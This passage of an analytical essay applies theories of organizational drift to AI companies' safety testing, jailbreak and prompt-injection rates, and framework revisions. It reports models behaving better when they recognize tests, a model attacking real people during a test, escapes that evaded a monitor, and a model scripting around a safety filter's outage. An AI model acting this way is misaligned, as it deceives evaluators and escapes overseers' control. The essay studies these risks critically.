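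Anthropic kept reporting the problem in later cards, though its wording varied. For Opus 4.8, it wrote of "some concerning hints." For Mythos 5, in June 2026, it called the rates significant, noted that the model did not always state its recognition, and introduced more detailed measurements. For Sonnet 5, it reported a significantly higher rate of stated recognition than in earlier models.

cheema's main criticism is that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives the frequency of recognition but little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour. Other researchers have tried to measure that. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the researcher added a line explaining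 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may help to explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A company therefore cannot correct its results by a standard amount, because the direction of the error depends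 on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test.

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. Otherwise, testers could excuse bad results because the model knew it was in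 a test, yet accept good results without the same scepticism.

### Harder to read as well as harder to test

Many measures of whether a model recognizes a test depend on reading what the model writes while it reasons. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for general readers.

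凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. It also reports a test in which UK AISI asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. When Mythos 5.2 did try to break out, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

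The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused. Across all episodes, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45). The test also used a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the most complicated escapes. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. If models write down less of their reasoning, they could mention that they recognize a test less often, even if they recognize tests more often.

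### What counts as passing

The tests of recognition compare each model with earlier ones, and neither UK AISI nor Anthropic has set a recognition rate at which a safety test stops counting. Much of the rest of the Mythos 5.1 card is also comparative. Anthropic rated the model's overall misbehaviour slightly worse than Opus 5's and better than Mythos 5's, and judged that its contribution to speeding up AI research was in line with current trends.

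With this kind of comparison, a company can approve a long series of steps that nobody would have approved as a single step. If each of ten models were 15 percent more capable than the last, every one would be on trend, but the tenth would be about four times as capable as the model before the first (1.15^10 ≈ 4.05).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's thresholds, which are meant to be fixed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what number would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for teams using Opus 5.5. "The frog continues to boil," he writes. He thinks most of Anthropic's judgments about its thresholds turn out well, but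 rejects the one on automated research because METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

The Mythos 5.1 card reports a test of how well a version without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. The score fell within the range associated with Anthropic's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, reasoning that the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models, and that the targets were simulated rather than human. Both objections are sound, but the simulated targets would have been just as serious a flaw if the score had been low. Setting aside an alarming result because of the test's defects comes close to the step in Vaughan's cycle where people reclassify a sign of danger. It would be safer to identify a test's defects and decide what a high score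 will mean before running it.

The long record of models recognizing tests looks like Vaughan's account more in form than in substance. An anomaly recurs, and the company examines it, publishes a reason for going ahead and releases the model. Cost-cutting cannot easily explain why models recognize tests more often, since the change seems to come from training and growing ability. But Anthropic has not started describing the problem as normal. It invented new measurements, stopped relying on a compromised set of scenarios and, in the Mythos 5.1 card, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after the summer's incidents. Continuing to release models while openly reporting the defect is closer to deliberately accepting a known risk than to normalization of deviance.

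OpenAI has also become more open about its testing. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each of its methods falls short and covers the problem of models recognizing tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an outside organization, will examine OpenAI's tests while working in its offices. Some of the apparent deterioration may therefore reflect better reporting, but better reporting cannot explain the increases measured in the same way from one model to the next.

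When a company is open about a danger but releases models anyway, normalization is a less likely explanation, though pressure remains a possible one. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI doubted the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI would have had no reason to write that if it had stopped seeing the danger, but it might have written it and kept going if it feared falling behind its rivals.

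## AI releases with known jailbreak and prompt-injection rates

AI developers release models knowing that attackers can sometimes get past the safeguards, and some publish how often attacks succeed. NASA's engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, so any burn was a departure from the design, but nobody expects a model to resist every attack. A measured failure rate is therefore deviance only if the company had promised something better or its customers had good reason to expect it.

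### What companies had promised

AI companies' promises about prompt injection are vague. Anthropic calls preventing it "one of our highest priorities", but in its prompt-injection results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it compares each model with others and does not state a rate that would stop a release. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers still have work to do on the problem. It advises companies that deploy agents (models that act for a user, for example by browsing or sending email) to add ordinary security controls, such as limiting what an agent can access.

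People now use AI agents that sometimes leak company data in tests. Some experts expected customers to be stricter. Tanium, a security company, quotes the computer scientist Zico Kolter as saying that nobody would use an agent that sometimes leaked a company's data. He was predicting demand rather than setting a rule, but customers who once agreed with him have become more tolerant.

The company's own record is therefore the most usable standard. If the test stays the same, outsiders can measure whether a new model is easier to attack than the previous one, and by how much.

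### Jailbreaks in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The institute's testers posed as attackers and, for every system they tried, found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. A jailbroken model answered harmful requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

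The effort needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. The institute tested two models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to find a new jailbreak for the second.

Other topics had much weaker protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant, since capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in attackers' success. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort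 companies put into defence and which systems they choose to defend best.

This unevenness fits Rasmussen's account better than Vaughan's. A company can leave a topic weakly defended because it spent its effort elsewhere, without anyone having examined the weakness and declared it acceptable. But the rise from minutes to hours shows companies moving away from the safety boundary while competing hard.

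### Published prompt-injection rates

Anthropic explains that browser agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because they read so much outside material and can take so many actions. The company reported progress against these attacks after the research preview of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave separate prompt-injection success rates for different uses. VentureBeat reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Anthropic's later tests used 14 computer-use scenarios, and these last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so they are probably the share of scenarios that attackers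 broke at least once.

The table shows later results from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, all for models with extended reasoning switched on. Fable models are Mythos models with stricter safeguards.

| Card and model | Computer use: successful attempts | Computer use: scenarios broken | Browser: successful attempts | Browser with strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026: Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
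| July 2026: Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026: Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 0% |
| July 2026: Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026: Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026: Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026: Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 0% |

The first three columns give results without safeguards specific to prompt injection. In the computer-use tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and had trained on the same scenarios. The browser tests allowed 10 attempts per scenario, with 129 scenarios in July and 110 in September. The September browser attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so newer models may appear more resistant than they are.

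Gray Swan, an outside security company, also compares developers. On its July benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0 percent chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 20.8 percent for GPT-5.5. On a larger version in September, the chance was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Anthropic reported these comparisons in its own cards, and the models did not all have the same safeguards.

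### One model with three rates

Published rates depend heavily on the attacker and the setup. In July, 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in coding tests. In September, 2.68 percent succeeded on the same scenarios, and 90.93 percent succeeded with a stronger attacker.

The first increase came largely from another safeguard. When Anthropic's filters flag a possible request for help with hacking, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. The September tests included these handovers for the first time, and Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which had no handovers, scored about 0.3 percent in both months.

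The effect was larger for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answered 99 percent of Fable 5's coding-test requests. Fable 5's rate was 9.70 percent, compared with 0.45 percent in July for Mythos 5, the same model without the handovers. A precaution against misuse had weakened protection against hijacking, and Rasmussen warned about this kind of side effect between departments. Ordinary users would see a much smaller effect, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 percent of sessions triggered the filters. The handovers did not weaken protection on Gray Swan's benchmark.

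The jump to 90.93 percent shows that a low score may not predict how a system will fare against an attacker who trains for longer. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers usually do not know their target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. It nevertheless made this attacker its main coding test for the future, whereas NASA had relaxed its standard for cracked turbine blades.

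### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate per attempt can give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

Attack attempts are correlated because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8 percent after one attempt to 78.6 percent after 200. If attempts were independent, it would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight. In the July computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine of the 14.

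The simple calculation can therefore overstate the danger to one well-defended task and understate the danger to many users at once. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents reading them share a weakness, the attacker may succeed in most of them rather than in a random 1 percent. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

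### The argument from the absence of a large attack

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalizing trust in unreliable systems. He wrote that they let models take consequential actions, usually without trouble, and over time relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

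In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post on Rehberger's essay of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm. Rehberger was describing a mistaken belief about safety, which is close to Vaughan's account. Willison's question points to missing counterpressure, since a company can understand the danger and still have little reason to spend money on it.

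Rehberger also used Vaughan's idea loosely, because a company that relaxes when nothing has happened has skipped the examination that NASA's engineers carried out. The company's behaviour looks more like the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken described. The near-miss experiments suggest that even experts are easily reassured in this way.

A year with few incidents is weak evidence of security if few people are attacking. More people were starting to attack by August 2026, when *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents. In December, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) described similar behavior by a large company. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating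 instructions. It said it would stop.

Other incidents of 2026 involved different weaknesses:

- Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July. One showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email and calendar. The fault was in the extension's code, so a test of the model would have missed it. The researchers rated it more severe if the user had let Claude act without asking.
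- Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported a leak during a routine code review. The agent could not find a file it needed, collected settings from across the computer and exposed live passwords, with no attacker involved.
- Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, covered what Spain's data protection agency called the country's first data breach by an AI agent. This was misuse of an agent rather than the hijacking of one.

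The password leak supports Rehberger's point that models can fail even without an attacker. None of these incidents shows that a company mistook the absence of attacks for safety by releasing a model or dropping a check because no attack had happened. In its cards, Anthropic argues from simulated attacks instead, and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a "false sense of security". Rehberger's argument may apply better to the businesses that deploy agents, which publish much less about their reasoning.

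### The developers' defence

Developers can reply that if they waited for perfect resistance, they would never release an agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier partly supports them. In August 2025, he wrote that no AI agent was secure against these attacks and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist (reposted in Willison, 2025). In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he still considered general prevention impossible but thought developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader objected that the weakness might not be permanent, because future designs might separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

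Layered safeguards provide most of the defence. Anthropic uses "probes" to check incoming material for hidden instructions, and a setting called auto mode adds a filter that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. At the 95 percent confidence level, that result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7 percent of similar scenarios.

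Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the two layers independently. In the coding results for the stronger attacker, the probes helped some models much more than others, which is a reason for caution about how independent any layers are.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
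| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

If the probes had stopped 80 percent of attacks regardless of the model, Sonnet 5's rate would have fallen to about 4 percent. The probes apparently missed many of the attacks that got past Sonnet 5. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the probes' would therefore make the combination look safer than it is.

A layer can also stop working. Anthropic found through monitoring that during an outage of auto mode's filter, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages. Such workarounds were rare, but this one resembles the shortcuts Rasmussen expected from human staff.

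### Rates, access and rivals

Measured jailbreak and prompt-injection rates mostly fell across releases. In computer-use tests, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 scenarios, and against Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in one or two. Coding may be an exception. Every attempt against Opus 4.6 failed in February, while 7.03 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in July's tests, but the attacker may have improved between the two.

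A falling rate is the opposite of the loosening that Vaughan described at NASA, but it does not prove that Anthropic's tolerance has tightened. Sonnet 5 resisted browser attacks better than the later Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic did not require later models to match its best result, and nobody outside the company knows what rate would have stopped a release.

Agents gained access and autonomy while jailbreak and prompt-injection rates stayed above zero. In July auto mode was an option in some Anthropic products, and by September it was the default permission setting in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The UK AI Security Institute also found that people increasingly trusted agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Rasmussen's account explains this growth well, because each extra permission saves someone effort. But auto mode also adds a defence, so making it the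 default was not only a matter of convenience.

The timing of releases is less informative. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Speed therefore mattered, but the conservative filters also wrongly blocked some users' requests, and the statement does not show that a particular rival prompted the launch. Launches are also likely to coincide by chance in a crowded market. If three rivals each launched a model every eight weeks at unrelated times, the chance of at least one launch in any given fortnight would be 58 percent (1 − 0.75^3).

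Rasmussen's account therefore fits the expansion of access better than Vaughan's does. Releasing a model with published failure rates looks more like deliberate acceptance of a known risk. Anthropic measures the weakness, still treats it as a defect, and keeps making the tests harder. Unless the company had earlier promised a lower rate, releasing the model does not deviate from its own standard. It would be deviance if the company let the rate rise and then used the higher rate to justify the next release.

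### Falling rates and total risk

Total harm depends on how often agents encounter attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. In a hypothetical example, agents encounter 1 million attacks in one year, 10 percent succeed and each success costs $100, for a total of $10 million. Two years later, only 1 percent of attacks succeed, but agents encounter 20 million of them, and the agents' greater access raises the damage per success to $200. Total harm has quadrupled to $40 million, even though each attack is a tenth as likely to succeed.

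The damage a successful attack can do matters as much as the success rate. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks on its September models by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. That is reassuring about those tests, but the same success rate would be far more serious for an agent that could move a company's money.

Exposure is probably growing too, because cheaper and faster agents will tend to do more work and read more untrusted material. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price of $8 in November and output up to 30 percent faster than the previous version's. To tell whether the total risk is falling, outsiders would need to know how many attacks agents meet in real use and how much harm the successful ones do, as well as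 the success rates in the system cards.

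## Revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks

System cards rarely state what result would have stopped a model's release. Safety frameworks are meant to specify this in advance. Old versions of the frameworks remain available, so outsiders can compare the wording to see which requirements changed.

Revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks are the closest public counterpart to the waivers and reviews in which NASA recorded its acceptance of O-ring damage. The match is imperfect because NASA was judging damage it had already found, while the frameworks mostly deal with models that nobody has built yet. A company can loosen a rule before the rule has ever stopped it from doing anything.

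### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Staff scored each model's risk in several categories, including cybersecurity and persuasion. This version set the "medium" limit on remaining risk that later appeared in GPT-4o's system card.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scores with two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently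 minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

OpenAI's new rule for releasing models is closer to the old one than Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) suggests. The article contrasted the new rule with the old ban on releasing anything above medium risk. But that ban applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards had lowered the score enough. The new rule requires much the same thing without a score, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

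In Version 2, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. The old text had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its new criteria, which require, among other things, that a harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility too.

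Another change concerned competitors. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a press report, linked the clause to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly.

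The rationale for the clause is that refusing dangerous help does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. That may be true of a single adjustment, but if every company had such a clause, one company's adjustment could justify the next. Suppose one developer's safeguards block half of all dangerous requests and its rivals' safeguards block 99 percent. One rival could cut its figure to 80 percent and still be more protective than the first developer. Another rival could then cite two competitors with weaker safeguards than its own. Each company would compare its safeguards with what others had already done, much as NASA's reviewers compared new erosion with old.

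Parts of version 2 were stricter. It requires safeguards against misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) when OpenAI widely uses a model with High cybersecurity abilities internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, calls this requirement much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but criticizes the new text for generally not stating how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

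In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judged whether the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands action on each risk in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. The framework requests research or evaluation for a small minority of the risks and demands it for none. It also allows OpenAI's chief executive to override every safety recommendation. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes these recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

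Coggins and colleagues studied what the text permits, which is a poor guide to what OpenAI will do. But under the override, leaders could relax the safeguards for one release without changing the framework, and anyone looking for drift in the revision history would not see it.

OpenAI first had to consider the Critical threshold in August 2026. Under its framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*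 (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

The framework clearly influenced what OpenAI did, which counts against the view that such documents have no effect. But "slow" is weaker than "halt". OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that the halt lasts only until it has specified suitable safeguards. The wording supports that reply, but it also lets OpenAI end a halt by writing the standard itself. In August the company promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release, but version 2 is still the latest published edition.

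### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

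Anthropic made the first major revision to its policy in October 2024, when it also listed requirements it had missed. It had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, judged that its lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. It had also failed to design one set of tests to establish the sixfold buffer the policy required, a margin for how much further a model could scale before becoming dangerous. The new policy dropped that number because Anthropic did not think anyone could yet estimate such a buffer confidently. The revision also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research.

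Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level that Anthropic associates with models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the company had to guard against, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

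On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional commitment to pause. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk from AI depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

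The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Three commitments depend on competitors, and the two that can require a delay apply only to models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
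- If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Still, Anthropic's promise to raise its safeguards if rivals were careful differs from OpenAI's clause, in which OpenAI reserved the right to lower its own if a rival was careless.

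Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for AI research. Under the 2025 text, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and Anthropic then had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and set the new one at AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

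Anthropic still addresses misaligned goals in another part of the policy, which covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. The company must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But a model no longer crosses a threshold just because it can do a junior researcher's job.

In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of AI progress rises. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restored the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though the tools had doubled the rate of progress. The policy also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast therefore does not show how close the company is to its threshold.

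According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think the February rewrite broke the company's promises, and some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. Their complaint has force because a commitment to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult. In April, Anthropic responded by adding to the text that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It must also explain itself if it justifies going ahead by comparing its own risks with other developers'. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve.

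### Eight changes compared

The table lists eight changes whose dates and wording outsiders can check. OpenAI announced the last one as a working rule ahead of its revised framework.

| Date and company | Old requirement | New requirement | Direction | Stated reason | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests at least every three months | Every six months | Looser | Rushed tests are worse | Tests finished three days late, with no known harm |
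| April 2025, OpenAI | Track persuasion | Stop tracking it | Looser | It does not fit the criteria for severe harm | No clear event |
| April 2025, OpenAI | No exception for rivals' conduct | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Looser | The risk would already have changed | More companies building frontier models |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Protect ASL-3 models from most sophisticated insiders | Exclude all such insiders | Looser | Insider theft adds little to the risk | Claude Opus 4 due for release in eight days |
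| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay required only in certain competitive situations | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Stronger competition, by Anthropic's account |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Threshold at automating entry-level AI research | Threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress | Looser | To capture the start of rapid self-improvement (explained in July) | Opus 4.6 hard to rule out under the old threshold |
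| April 2026, Anthropic | No right for the Trust to call for outside review of risk reports | The Trust can require it | Stricter | None given in the changelog | No clear event |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Monitor the training and internal use it considered riskiest | Monitor all training and tests with tools for its most capable models | Stricter | Safeguards must stay ahead of the risks | The July break-in and Astra's test results |

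Six of the eight changes in the table loosen the policies, but that proportion does not measure either policy's overall direction because the table omits several tightenings. These include OpenAI's 2025 rules on misaligned models and Anthropic's 2024 threshold for AI research.

### The test proposed by Barkett and colleagues

Barkett and colleagues think histories like these can show whether AI companies are drifting. They draw four mechanisms from earlier disasters and argue that all are now at work in AI development. Two of them, production pressure and structural secrecy, are also part of Vaughan's account. The third is false assurance from prior success, which leads people to treat each release that passes without catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and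 Barkett and colleagues compare this with the arrangement that let Boeing's employees do much of the official safety analysis for the 737 MAX.

They write that policy revisions and the departures of safety researchers are consistent with AI companies normalizing deviance, but that "consistency is not proof", because both might also occur at organizations that were learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

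Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company's revisions should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. A researcher could test this by coding every revision of every framework and comparing its date with the dates of both kinds of event. They also expect normalization to make the language more permissive and clauses about competitors more entrenched, while learning would qualify or strengthen the thresholds.

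The test would be useful, but it does not detect the process that Vaughan described. Loosening a framework after a rival's launch points to Rasmussen's account. Vaughan's process starts when an organization survives an anomaly, and that anomaly is itself new safety information. NASA's decisions on the O-rings in 1984 and 1985 followed new reports of damage and did not depend on a competitor. A test based on timing alone would classify those decisions as learning, even though normalization of deviance got its name from this case.

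Checking whether a revision loosened or tightened a rule, as well as when it was made, identifies NASA's mistake. But it doesn't show whether pressure or normalization caused the revision, because both loosen rules. It also can't rule out learning, which can sometimes loosen a rule too.

### A three-way version

A better test would record what came before each change, which way the rule moved and what evidence supported the move.

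| Explanation | What comes before | Direction | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration under pressure | A rival's move, a launch date or a rising cost | Looser | None needed |
| Normalization of deviance | An anomaly that did no harm | Looser | Mainly the absence of harm |
| Learning | A finding that could have gone either way | Either | The finding itself |

Three of the eight changes fit the pressure explanation best. The clearest case is the end of Anthropic's commitment to pause, because the company named competition as a reason and had little to gain by admitting it. OpenAI's rival clause is also explicitly about competitors. The exclusion of insiders is a less certain case. Anthropic made that change just before a launch, as NASA did with its waiver of March 1983, but Anthropic gave a specific argument about who was likely to steal a model, and that argument may be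 right.

Two changes look more like normalization. In one, Anthropic overran its testing limit by three days, reviewed the lapse, found little risk and extended the limit in its policy by three months. This is close to Vaughan's sequence, although the anomaly was a missed deadline rather than a surprise about the hazard. The company's point about rushed tests is reasonable, but it published no comparison of rushed and unrushed tests that could have proved it wrong. Pressure to save work may also have contributed, since the new limit allows less frequent testing.

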